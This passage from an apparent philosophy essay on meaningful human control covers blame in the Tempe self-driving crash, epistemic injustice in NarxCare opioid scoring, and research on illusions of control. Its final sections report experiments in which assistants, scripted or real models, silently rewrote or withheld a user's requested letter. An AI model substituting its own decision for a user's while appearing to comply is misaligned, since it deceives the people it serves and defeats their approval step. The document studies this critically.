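Arizona also had time to act. It welcomed companies to test self-driving cars without first submitting a safety plan for approval. The state may have lacked the engineers to judge such a plan, but it could have hired some or refused permission until it had them. The federal regulator invited companies to publish safety assessments but didn't require them to.

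Abbink and colleagues list the questions that arise after such harm: whether the organisation should have prevented the errors, whether the system needed a different design, whether the user should have intervened and whether legislation should have kept the system out of use. In Tempe, the answer to each is at least partly yes. The arrangement also resembles that of the programmers and commanders. The software's delay was tolerable only if an alert human was ready to brake, and Uber did too little to ensure that one was.

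The legal consequences were less evenly spread. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminally charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Hart's test may well support her conviction, since she could have put the phone away. But a criminal court only asks whether the defendant had enough opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, not how that opportunity compares with everyone else's. Assessing control requires that comparison. The company and the state had far more opportunity than the operator did, and Herzberg had the least, since she had no part in any of these decisions.

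### Blame for crashes that drivers can't avoid

The public also tends to blame the driver. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) compared the blame people assign after such crashes with human performance research on drivers' ability to stay vigilant. Participants in the experiment blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

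The experiment measured what people think and can't establish whether they are right. A charitable explanation is that they were tracing, and thought the driver, like the drunk driver, was at fault earlier, for letting her attention wander when she knew she might have to take over. TU Delft's 2022 summary of the research reports that the public expects drivers to stay vigilant and supervise the car.

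Tracing justifies blame only if the driver had the capacity and opportunity to act differently at the earlier time. The drunk driver could have refused a drink. A driver can put away her phone, and we can fairly blame her if she doesn't. But she can't decide once and for all to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens, because attention fades involuntarily. She could have left the automation off, but we can fairly blame her for using it only if she understood how badly people supervise it.

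Manufacturers often answer that drivers accept the duty to stay vigilant in the terms of use. Hart's comparison with contracts helps explain why this reply is weak. Consent normally counts because it expresses an informed choice, and a mistake about what one is agreeing to can undermine it. Hart notes that the law makes an exception to protect people who relied on an agreement in good faith. A manufacturer that sells a car on this condition, knowing that drivers can't meet it, has a weak claim to that protection.

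## What makes the capacity and opportunity fair

Hart, Brink and Nelkin call an opportunity fair if it was good enough to justify blaming a person who wasted it. A chance to influence a technology could be fair in this sense. But "fair" could also mean that everyone affected has an equal chance, or that no injustice has reduced anyone's chance.

### Enough, equal or free of unjust barriers

These meanings usually go together, but not always. Here are three ways the taxi company might ask the residents how fast its driverless taxis should go.

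In one version, a burst water main closes the main road, so the taxis have to use the residents' street that night. The company phones every resident and gives each two minutes to answer. Their chances are equal and nobody has wronged them, but two minutes isn't enough, and it would be silly to hold them responsible for the speed.

In another version, the residents have a month to think and a public meeting. Vera has flu on the night of the meeting, so she sends a letter, which the company reads. She has enough of a chance to influence the result that she shares responsibility for it. Her neighbours have a better chance because they can answer objections, but this difference isn't due to any injustice.

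In the last version, everyone attends the meeting, but the company has let residents know that it will cancel its free rides to the clinic if they complain. The threat affects everyone equally, and most people could resist it. So the residents' chances are equal and perhaps sufficient, but the company had no right to reduce them.

No single meaning of "fair" is enough. If a chance only had to be good enough to justify blame, the owners of the largest houses could dine with the company's director every month, as long as everyone else had a leaflet and a vote. Strict equality would let the company cancel the meeting because Vera is ill, which would help nobody. It would also give someone who rides through once a year as much say as a family living beside the road. A rule against unjust barriers best explains what is wrong with the dinners and the threat, but people disagree about which barriers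 are unjust.

It seems best to combine them. Everyone should have enough of a chance, nobody should face unjust barriers, and whoever runs the process should have to justify any inequality that remains. The company can justify giving more weight to the family beside the road because they have more at stake, but it can't justify the dinners this way.

It is easier to recognise a threat as a barrier than to notice that people don't believe or understand what someone says.

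### How dominant reasons pass for relevant ones

In a 2007 book, the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two kinds of epistemic injustice, which is a wrong done to someone as a knower. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker's word less credit than it deserves because of a prejudice about the sort of person the speaker is. For example, a doctor may dismiss a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it. Before doctors recognised postpartum depression, a woman who had it might have struggled to say what was wrong, even to someone ready to believe her.

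In his chapter on the social dimensions of control, Santoni de Sio connects control with these injustices. Before a system can track the relevant reasons, somebody has to find out what they are. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report his warning that, under epistemic injustice, people risk confusing relevant reasons with dominant ones. Designers can consider only reasons they hear, understand and believe. If they discount some people's reasons without noticing, they will mistake the reasons of more powerful people for a complete list.

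Testing may not reveal the mistake. If the testers use the designers' list, the system can pass every test while ignoring whatever the list left out.

### What NarxCare measures

The main example in Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's paper is NarxCare, the opioid risk score. American states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, and NarxCare summarises each patient's record for doctors and pharmacists. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it.

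Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2024), a manual from the software's maker, explains how it calculates a patient's score for narcotics. For each factor, it compares the patient with other people in the state's database over four periods of up to two years, and gives a value from 0 to 99 for each period. It averages these values and then weights the factors. The manual's sample patient has used 15 prescribers and 6 pharmacies in two years:

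| Factor | Average value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Number of pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping prescriptions | 57 | 2 | 114 |

The points add up to 504, and dividing by the total weight of 8 gives 63. The final digit, 2, is the patient's number of active prescriptions, so the score is 632 out of a possible 999. According to the manual, about 1% of patients score 600 or more.

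The numbers of prescribers and pharmacies contribute 138 of the 504 points, whatever the patient's reasons for using so many. The manual describes a man with back pain who scores 671 after seeing 17 prescribers in a year, and explains that his clinic may have changing staff, or that he may have to rely on emergency departments because he lacks access to regular care. The software could give the same score to a man who collected pills to sell, so the manual tells clinicians to look at the details and never to refuse medication because of a score alone.

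A separate score summarises the risk of dying from an accidental overdose. Bamboo Health developed it by comparing over 5,000 people who had died this way with 500,000 patients who hadn't. The most important of its nine inputs is the total opioid dose over the past year, which includes medicines for treating opioid addiction, so getting treatment can raise a patient's score. The score also doesn't count illegal opioids, which, according to the manual, have become a much larger cause of overdose deaths.

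The company later tested this score on about 400 people who had died of an overdose and 32,000 who hadn't. It flagged 63% of those who died and 59% of those who didn't. That means about 250 correct warnings and 19,000 false ones, or one death for every 76 people flagged. (The manual reports that 52% of warnings were correct, but this fits its other figures only if half the people tested had died.) The score does carry some information, since the odds of dying were over four times as high for people who scored 500 or more as for those who scored below 200, but a warning by itself is weak evidence against a patient.

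In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the overdose model from its published description, using Californian prescription records and a large set of insurance claims. Between 1% and 32% of their models' warnings were correct, compared with the 75% that Bamboo Health reported for its original data. The rebuilt models predicted addiction treatment and opioid-related diagnoses rather than deaths, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Much of the gap may also arise because these outcomes are rare, since even a good test gives mostly false warnings about rare events.

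The inputs to the scores are also in dispute. *Dosing Discrimination* (Oliva, 2022) lists patients' criminal records, history of sexual trauma, method of payment and distance travelled among them. Bamboo Health denies that NarxCare has ever contained criminal or sexual assault histories and says that its analytics don't use payment method. Its manual doesn't list distance as an input either, so rural patients who blame their scores on long journeys may be wrong about the cause. But they may still be right that poor access to care counts against them, since it can force people to see many prescribers. When Marketplace's *Artificial intelligence may influence whether you can get pain medication* (2023) appeared, the company had not shared its specific formula, which made it hard for patients to know which input to object to.

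### A patient's word against a score

The woman with endometriosis could have explained her pet's medication in a sentence if anyone at the hospital had asked. Better software might sort out the pets' prescriptions, but it would not show a doctor how bad her pain was or which treatments she had already tried.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a study of insured Americans whom a common rule would label "doctor and pharmacy shoppers" because they had obtained opioids from about five prescribers and five pharmacies within 90 days. The study didn't test NarxCare itself. Cancer patients often see several specialists, so many of those the rule would flag probably had good reasons for the pattern, but their records still needed explaining because a diagnosis doesn't prove that every prescription was appropriate.

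Records can also make patients look safer than they are. *Prescription Monitoring Program Review Among Patients with Cancer Receiving Opioids*, a study at a palliative care clinic, found that prescription records identified far fewer patients with concerning behaviour than clinical review and urine tests did. Listening to patients therefore means finding out more than the record contains, and it doesn't require believing everything they say.

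Doctors have legal reasons not to rely on what they find out. Oliva explains that most states require them to check the database before they prescribe these drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration, the federal agency that polices controlled drugs, searches the same data for doctors who seem to prescribe too much. It can investigate them and take away their permission to prescribe such drugs, and some face arrest and prison. A doctor who wrongly refuses a patient runs much less risk. In one study that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio quote, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying records unless the condition was acute and verifiable, and chronic pain is often neither.

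A doctor may thus believe a patient completely and still refuse her. Her word makes no difference to her treatment, even though the doctor has no prejudice against her and so commits no testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. The doctor's own judgement makes no difference either, which Pozzi and Santoni de Sio count as a wrong to the doctor as a professional. Herzog and Branford (2025), in *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, likewise argue that such software risks excluding both patients and medical staff.

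Doctors and advocates say that rules against opioid abuse still leave some people with chronic pain without the relief they need (Olinger, 2026, *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say*).

### Three obstacles

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways epistemic injustice can keep patients' reasons out of a system like NarxCare. The three can occur together, but each affects a different part of the definition of control.

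**Objectification** means treating a person as a mere source of information, like a blood sample, rather than as someone who can inform others. A doctor who reads a patient's prescription record and asks her nothing objectifies her. This denies her the *opportunity* to explain her situation, even though she may be able to. Using data without asking the patient isn't always wrong. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that a radiologist can often read a scan without hearing much from the patient. But a prescription record leaves out things that only the patient can supply.

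**Lost capacity** affects the patient herself. If doctors repeatedly dismiss her, she may lose confidence in her own knowledge and eventually become unable to participate fully in the conversation. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this with the philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that girls throw a ball differently from boys because they have absorbed society's expectations of them, not because of biology. The evidence for this obstacle is indirect. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite studies in which clinicians who saw a worrying record often ended the conversation or kept the information to themselves. These studies don't show that such treatment wears patients down, although that is plausible.

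Even a confident patient whose doctor asks her questions may **silence herself**. She expects the doctor to ignore or misunderstand most of what she could say, so she only confirms or denies symptoms. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this "testimonial smothering". The patient still has the capacity to speak and, on paper, the opportunity, but she lacks a *fair* opportunity because past injustice has made speaking openly risky and apparently pointless. Oliva cites research showing that patients who sense distrust are less forthcoming about their symptoms. She reports a survey in which more than half of opioid patients described an experience with prescription monitoring that left them feeling criminalised, stigmatised or humiliated. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

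Self-silencing is especially hard to detect because the doctor may conclude that the patient had nothing to add. Designers can make the same mistake when they ask people for their views and get short, agreeable answers.

### From control to justice

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio conclude that people who care about control over medical AI must also care about social justice. Their argument can be set out as follows:

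1. Patients and clinicians need meaningful human control over medical AI to protect their moral agency.
2. They have such control only if the system responds to their relevant reasons, and it can't respond to reasons that never reach it.
3. Epistemic injustice prevents some of these reasons from reaching it.
4. Epistemic injustice typically depends on social structures of power.
5. So protecting their control requires changing those structures.

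The first premise is a moral claim, and for patients it rests on the view that they are entitled to help decide their own care. The second follows from the tracking condition. The third and fourth are largely empirical, and the conclusion also assumes that smaller changes wouldn't be enough. A hospital could require doctors to record the patient's explanation before acting on a score, and a state could protect doctors who prescribe in good faith. These measures wouldn't end prejudice against people in pain, but they might let many more reasons affect treatment. The argument therefore supports removing the barriers around a technology, and wider social change only to the extent that local measures fail.

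*Privilege Under Review* (Hummel, 2026) challenges the third premise. It points out that people often presume epistemic injustice in medicine without showing that it occurred. A clinician who trusts software too much merely because it is software need not be prejudiced against the patient. Giving someone's opinion little weight can also be right. Airline passengers, for example, have a strong interest in a safe flight, but most know too little to advise the pilot.

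He still thinks the charge against NarxCare is justified. Its scores have serious accuracy problems, and doctors in practice have to use it, so it overrides patients and clinicians who know something relevant. He mentions a validation study of one NarxCare measure in which the patients it wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. However, Marketplace quotes a peer-reviewed study that found the scores could be a useful first screen, though a first screen is only useful if a proper conversation follows.

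Hummel's point about prejudice matters more for blame than for control. A patient has no more influence when her doctor trusts the software too much than when her doctor despises her. A barrier can therefore take away her opportunity even if nobody is prejudiced, although it may then be wrong to call anyone unjust. If the hospital knows about the barrier and leaves it in place, there is a much stronger case for calling the situation unfair.

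His point about accuracy leads to a distinction between deciding what problem to solve and solving it. If a future score predicted overdoses far better than any doctor or patient could, the doctor should trust it about the risk. But the score could not determine how much risk is worth taking for a night without pain, or whether the hospital should aim for fewer prescriptions or less suffering. Patients would still need a say in those questions, however accurate the score became.

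Hummel also denies that control always requires epistemic justice, because the human reasons that a system should track include many others, such as the patient's health, which could sometimes outweigh justice. This seems right about what doctors should do, all things considered, but it doesn't follow that the patient keeps her control. A hospital that ignores her views to save her life may be acting well, but it would be clearer to say that it gave up some of her control for the sake of her health.

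#### Would anyone have control in an unjust society?

Every society contains some injustice. If any injustice ruled out control, nobody would ever have had control over any technology, and the concept would be useless for comparing a good hospital with a bad one.

This objection succeeds against an all-or-nothing requirement. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio avoid it when they write of *increasing* control by *reducing* epistemic injustice, which treats both as matters of degree. An injustice also matters here only if it affects a person's influence over the technology in question. A patient may earn an unfairly low wage and still have a fair say in her treatment, if the wage doesn't prevent her from seeing a doctor or make the doctor doubt her. However, this reply leaves open how much injustice is compatible with control, and any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

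#### Does this turn control into justice?

One can also object that the argument makes justice part of the meaning of control. People would then lack control over an unfair system by definition, and nobody would need to study NarxCare to find this out. It would also be hard to express the obvious truth that powerful people can have a great deal of control and have it unjustly.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio can answer that they treat epistemic justice as something that makes control possible. One can check whether a barrier stops a patient's reasons from reaching the system, without first deciding whether the barrier is unjust. The wider conception can't rely entirely on this answer, because its definition includes the word "fair".

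Meaningful human control includes only one part of justice, which is fairness in people's chances to influence a technology. The residents of the taxi street could have fair chances and use them to send all the taxis past a poorer neighbourhood. This would be unjust, even though their control was fair to one another. The poorer neighbours might prevent it if they also had a fair say, as people affected by the taxis, but they could still lose the vote. We can also say without contradiction that a company has operational control over its taxis while the people affected lack meaningful control. The concept still overlaps with justice, which seems acceptable because it is meant to describe a relation between people as well as one between a person and a machine.

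### Why being asked is not enough

On paper, NarxCare patients have several ways to be heard. Appriss Health's *About NarxCare*, an information sheet from before the company became Bamboo Health, tells providers to always discuss their concerns with a patient before changing her treatment. Bamboo Health says patients can't open NarxCare themselves but can ask their state for the underlying data, request corrections and complain to the medical board.

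KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes a patient named Amirault, whom doctors had refused the opioid Percocet. She said nobody had told her about a score. She found people discussing NarxCare in a Facebook group for chronic pain and became convinced that it had harmed her care. She may be wrong, since doctors can refuse opioids for other reasons. But a patient who doesn't know about a score can't contest it. The right to correct errors wouldn't help her much either, because the things she thinks counted against her were true. She had been ill, had undergone many operations and had seen different doctors.

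One might try to solve such problems by inviting patients to help design the software. Two established approaches, value-sensitive design and participatory design, try to include the people a technology affects. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report the criticism that these approaches often don't let people present their reasons in their own terms. Designers collect what people say, translate it into technical language and use it to answer questions the designers chose. The design justice movement, which Sasha Costanza-Chock describes in a 2020 book, calls this "extractive" because participants give their time and knowledge but designers keep the power to decide how these are used.

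Suppose the taxi company pays for a friendly workshop and invites every resident. It asks them to choose between 20 and 40 km/h and to mark on a map where their children cross the road. One resident says that the street should not be a through road. The facilitator thanks her and writes "prefers 20". The company then uses the map to find good places to pick up passengers. Everyone has had an equal turn to speak, but the facilitator has left out her objection, and the company has used the residents' knowledge for its own plan.

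Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that even ideal participation would not guarantee justice or control. Even if designers invited everyone and did not want to exclude anybody, some people would still say little because of how others had treated them before. Pozzi notes that criticism of unfair algorithms often focuses on the technology and neglects the social conditions around it. Making the algorithm fairer or the workshop better would not make a distrustful doctor listen.

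They therefore want patients and professionals to have a stronger position in decisions about whether to introduce a technology and how to design it. They call for long-term research programmes, protected spaces for experiments with other ways of innovating, and regulation of the large companies that now set the direction. They don't give a procedure for achieving these aims, and they leave the details to future research. TU Delft's research centre on meaningful human control also lists the role of social justice and of empowering underrepresented groups among the topics it is still exploring.

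For the workshop to give residents a fair chance, they need to be able to change the question as well as answer it, see their reasons recorded in words they recognise, and turn to someone outside the company who can make it respond. Even then, taking part requires time, and people who are ill, poor or used to being ignored often have the least to spare. Paying them, meeting them in places they already go, and returning to those who said nothing would help.

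## How people come to believe they have control they lack

The resident whose objection to through traffic became "prefers 20" in the facilitator's notes may go home believing she helped shape the taxi company's plans. If so, she has an illusion of control, because she believes she has more influence over the outcome than she does.

The size of the illusion is the gap between believed and actual influence. Suppose the company installs a button beside the school crossing, and parents believe that pressing it slows the next taxi from 40 to 20 km/h, when it actually slows the taxi only to 35. They think they have taken 20 km/h off its speed but have taken off only 5, so they overestimate their influence by 15 km/h. If the button worked fully and they thought it was a dummy, they would underestimate their influence. That isn't an illusion of control, but it can also reduce people's control, since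 few of them press a button they believe to be useless.

This definition concerns influence, not success. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, the psychology paper that made the phenomenon famous, defined it as expecting a higher chance of success than the facts justify. On her definition, a gambler who trusts his luck has an illusion even if he doesn't think he affects the draw. Parents who rightly expect the taxis to pass slowly have no illusion, even if the button makes no difference. The wider conception of control is about whether people's own actions make a difference, so it needs the definition based on influence.

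### Four kinds of illusion

Some controls do nothing. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, mention fake buttons at pedestrian crossings and fake buttons for closing lift doors. People defend these buttons by saying that little depends on them and that they give a sense of control. The "less outrage" setting in the imaginary news app B was also fake.

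Other controls do less than they seem to. The button at the school crossing might slow the company's own taxis but not those of a partner firm that uses the same road. This limit is harder to notice than a dummy button, because parents see some taxis slow down when they press.

A control can also work as described but affect only something trivial. The company might let the residents vote on the sound its taxis make when reversing, and use the sound they choose, after deciding the route and the speed by itself. Nobody has lied to the residents about the sound. They are mistaken only if they think that influencing it gives them influence over the taxis in general.

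Finally, people can have formal authority that they can't use in practice. A residents' committee might have the power to suspend the taxi service, but only if all 200 residents sign a petition within an hour. A doctor who is afraid to disagree with a high NarxCare score has the same kind of authority. She may know how little she can do, but her patients and the hospital's managers may still wrongly believe that a doctor's judgement settles each case.

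Someone who presses the button a few hundred times and measures the taxis' speed can discover that the button is a dummy or only partly works. The same kind of test would not expose the illusion of control in the vote on the reversing sound or in the committee's power to suspend the service. One has to ask who decides everything other than the sound, and whether anyone has ever managed to use the power to suspend.

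### Choosing a lottery ticket

Langer suspected that people become overconfident about chance events when those events resemble tasks that require skill. Over six studies, according to Clark and Wohl (2021), she identified four features that could lead people to confuse chance with skill: choice, involvement, competition and familiarity.

*The Deployment of Personal Luck* describes her best-known experiment, in which an experimenter approached people at work and asked them to buy a lottery ticket. Some buyers picked their ticket from an array, while others took the one the experimenter handed them. Before the draw, the experimenter asked how much they would sell it for. Monson, James and colleagues (2024) report in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* that buyers who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67, while the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance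 of winning.

In one experiment, some participants engaged with their lottery ticket over several days and others all at once. On the day of the draw, they could exchange it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. Clark and Wohl report that 64% of those who had engaged over several days kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. This seems to be stronger evidence than a high asking price, because the people who kept their tickets turned down a better chance of winning.

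But people can hold on to a ticket without thinking it is more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that Langer's tickets showed different football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose one may have liked it more. They may also have expected to feel worse about giving away a winning ticket if they had chosen it themselves.

A third explanation is that people who choose a ticket can take the one they already believe is lucky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people pick from three tickets and 100 others receive one at random, and that 30 people in each group believe the middle ticket is lucky. In the group that picks, all 30 will take the middle ticket and say it has a better chance than the others. In the other group, only about 10 of the 30 will get it. About three times as many people will therefore overrate their own ticket in the group that picked,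 even though picking changed nobody's beliefs.

Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to separate these explanations. In one, participants received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. A winning bet paid six times the amount bet. People bet 21 cents on average, whether they or the computer picked the number. Choice also made no difference when the odds were hard to calculate or unknown, or when the prize was a chocolate with a mystery flavour. Where choosers seemed more confident, it was because of beliefs they already held about the options.

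The final experiment hid a $1 bonus at random in one of three boxes. Participants learned that the boxes had equal chances and then estimated the chance for each. Monson and colleagues repeated it with 3,064 people and counted everyone who gave any box a chance outside 33–34%:

| When participants gave their estimates | Share with unequal estimates |
|---|---|
| Before anyone selected a box | 20.7% |
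| After receiving a box at random | 22.2% |
| After choosing a box | 22.0% |

About a fifth of the participants thought the boxes differed, whether or not they had a choice. This belief was more common among people with more severe gambling problems and among superstitious people, such as those who trusted horoscopes. Much earlier attempts to replicate Langer's result also failed. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried four times to replicate her findings and those of a related study, without success.

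The evidence is now strong that merely choosing between equal lottery options rarely creates an illusion of control. The evidence on involvement, competition and familiarity is much weaker, since these replications mostly didn't test them. The findings also have limited relevance to buttons and settings. The experimenters truthfully told participants that all the boxes were equal, so anyone who believed otherwise had ignored what they heard. A parent who presses a button marked "slow taxis" can wrongly believe that it slows taxis without any special bias, because she trusts the company's label.

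### Settings that do nothing

Researchers have also tested how people react to dummy settings. For *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues ran an interview study and an online study using an experimental Twitter feed with a slider meant to control how popular the displayed posts were. The slider worked for some participants and shuffled the posts at random for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. According to Hsu and colleagues, the dummy slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

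The participants' explanations may matter more than their satisfaction. When the feed didn't match what they expected, users often took responsibility for the mismatch, even when the slider was random. This helps to explain how the illusion of control can survive experience. A surprising post is evidence that the slider doesn't work, but a user who thinks she set it wrong will adjust it and keep believing that it works.

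Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues tested the effect again on 762 people from a representative panel of American adults. Each person browsed a feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting and saw posts in either chronological or random order. Others had the working slider, the dummy slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Satisfaction differed most between the group with the working slider and the group with the random feed and no setting, by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Further experiments with regular Twitter users also found only small differences.

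One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the feed in the earlier study showed ten posts at a time. Moving the slider, even the dummy, brought up new posts, which people may have wanted. In the later study, they could scroll freely during their minute. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from a real benefit rather than an illusion.

In the later study, only 28% of the people with a dummy slider used it, which kept its average effect small. Using it raised the estimated probability that a person felt in control from 8% to 12%. The estimate for using the working slider was similar, though both are uncertain. Neither slider gave people much sense of control. A dummy slider would probably do little to make a company's users more satisfied. But a small gain in satisfaction doesn't mean that few people were fooled, since someone can believe that a slider works and still not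 like the result.

### Settings that do less than people think

Settings in commercial products often give users some control, but less than they think. Facebook let people restrict who could see their data to "Friends Only", but it still shared the data with outside apps that those friends used. Hsu and colleagues report that a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. They also note that the Norwegian Consumer Council, a public body that represents consumers, calls such misleading settings an "illusion of control".

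The "Friends Only" label was false on any ordinary reading, but other labels are accurate and still easily misunderstood. Some users thought that a Facebook setting that turned off "ads based on data from partners" would also stop the company from tracking them, which it didn't. Google's Incognito mode sounds as if it hides people from everyone, and a court ordered the company to make clear to users that it could still track them. These cases show that people misread such settings, but not how many people do so or how wrong they are.

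No amount of personal experience would correct some of these illusions. A parent at the crossing can at least watch the next taxi, but a Facebook user can't see what an app does with her data, so she couldn't learn from observation that her "Friends Only" setting has failed.

### When real control hides the lack of it

Control over one thing can also distract people from their lack of control over another. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein studied this in privacy decisions in *Misplaced Confidences*. They distinguish releasing information from what happens to it afterwards. People usually control what they post but have little control over how others use it, and that use poses most of the danger.

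In their first study, 132 students were given 40 optional questions for a new campus networking site. The researchers told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish a random half of them. The second group faced less risk but had less control over whether their answers became public. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

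The second group is unlikely to have skipped questions out of laziness, even though their answers might never appear. Brandimarte and colleagues argue that lazy participants would have skipped the laborious questions, whereas these participants skipped the intrusive ones in particular and wrote about as much as the others in answer to open questions. The students may also have disliked the lottery for reasons unrelated to control.

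A second study, with 200 students, varied the audience as well. Some participants read that only students could see the site, and others that teachers could see it too. Adding teachers made people clearly less willing to answer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but made much less difference when it was certain. This is the best evidence in the paper for distraction, because people who felt in control of the release paid less attention to who would read their answers.

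The third study gave people more control instead of less. Its 134 participants received ten yes-or-no questions about topics such as stealing, lying and drugs, with the answers intended for publication in a research bulletin. For one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. The others also had to tick a box to allow publication, either one box for all their answers or one for each question. People with boxes could protect themselves by not answering or by not ticking, yet they published more. Those with a separate box for every question published the most. Another group could also choose whether to publish their gender, age and country of birth. These details would make them much easier to identify, and every one of them agreed to publish all three.

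These participants were right that the boxes determined what the researchers would publish. If they had an illusion, it was that control over publication protected them from what readers might do next. The researchers didn't ask them what they believed about that. Participants did report less concern about privacy when they had more control, which fits a false sense of security, but some may have understood the risk and accepted it. Brandimarte and colleagues say that there was no objective standard for whether participants revealed too much.

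### A little influence over a forecast

People may also accept a system more readily if they can change it slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) starts from the finding that people often reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. In the first study, 288 participants predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They could get help from a statistical model, and learned that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

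One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and using only their own. A second group could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model. A third could overrule the model for 10 of the 20 students. A fourth saw all the model's predictions and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

Across three studies, people were considerably more likely to choose a prediction model if they could modify it, and their predictions were better as a result. How much they could modify it mattered surprisingly little. People who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

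The participants knew exactly how much they could change, so they weren't under an illusion of control. They wanted some influence, had a little, and benefited from it. But an institution could use the same effect to win acceptance while giving up little control. Suppose a hospital let doctors adjust a patient's NarxCare score by up to 10 points. A patient who scored 632 would still have at least 622, which is in roughly the top 1%. If being able to adjust the score made the doctors more comfortable with it, they might stop asking who decided what went into it.

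Two recent arguments extend this worry to systems that select people's options. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing* describes an "autonomy paradox", in which personalised choices make people feel more autonomous while rankings steer what they notice. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI could play a growing part in causing what people do while they still feel they are the cause. Neither measures how often this happens to real users. Choosing from options that somebody else selected also can't be enough to create an illusion of control, since every restaurant menu would then create one. A diner is mistaken about her influence only if she thinks the menu lists everything the kitchen could cook, or that she helped to write it.

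### An assistant that writes a different letter

AI assistants create another opportunity for error because people often approve text they didn't write. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when an assistant changes a decision while appearing to carry it out. In the main experiment, 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending the startup to other investors. When a leading investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies.

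For some participants, the assistant wrote a letter cancelling the investment. For others, it first questioned the decision, objected to it openly or offered its opinion. For the last group, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change. Participants could see the whole letter and could send it, ask for changes or hold it back.

| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
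|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned the decision, citing earlier conversations | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Offered its opinion first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Objected openly | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrote a suspension without saying so | 12% | 75% | 13% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent a letter that did something other than what they had asked for. They rated the assistant no more likely to have questioned their decision, or tried to change their mind, than did people whose assistant had obeyed.

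The experiment shows that an unannounced change can pass through a human approval step most of the time, but it doesn't establish that these 45 people had an illusion of control. It didn't measure how much control they felt they had, or whether they noticed the change. After sending the letter, 34 of them said that they wanted a suspension. The other 11 said they still wanted to cancel, which suggests more clearly that they had missed the change but doesn't prove it, because people's stated wishes were unstable even when the assistant obeyed. In that group, 26 of 60 ended up saying that they wanted a suspension, and since only 7 people had sent nothing, at least 19 of the 26 must have sent a cancellation.

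Real models can make such changes too. In another of Yang's studies, six models from earlier in 2026 each discussed a stock market listing with a simulated company founder. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Over 90 runs, the models wrote the email as requested 9 times and withheld it 45 times. In the other 36 runs, they wrote an email that only paused or delayed the listing. All the runs used one scenario, which Yang designed to create a conflict with the earlier conversation, so these numbers don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use.

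### Where the false belief comes from

People can have an illusion of control without anyone having tried to mislead them. If lightning destroys the wiring of the button at the school crossing, the parents will overestimate their influence until somebody notices the damage. The people who thought one of three equal boxes was luckier brought that belief with them. Some Facebook users took an accurate label to mean more than it did. Whether an illusion amounts to manipulation depends partly on what the people responsible for it knew and did.

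A feeling of control is not always mistaken. Brandimarte and colleagues mention that people feel safer driving than flying, partly because they feel more in control at the wheel. Drivers do have more control than airline passengers, but driving is much more dangerous. They misjudge the risk, and telling them that their control is an illusion would only replace that false belief with another.

To identify an illusion of control, one has to know both what influence people believe they have and what influence they actually have. Whether they feel in control is a poor guide to what they believe. A parent who says that the button at a crossing gives her a sense of control might think it slows a taxi by 20 km/h, or by 5, or she might just like having something to press while she waits.

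## Why an illusion of control wrongs people, and why it must be ruled out

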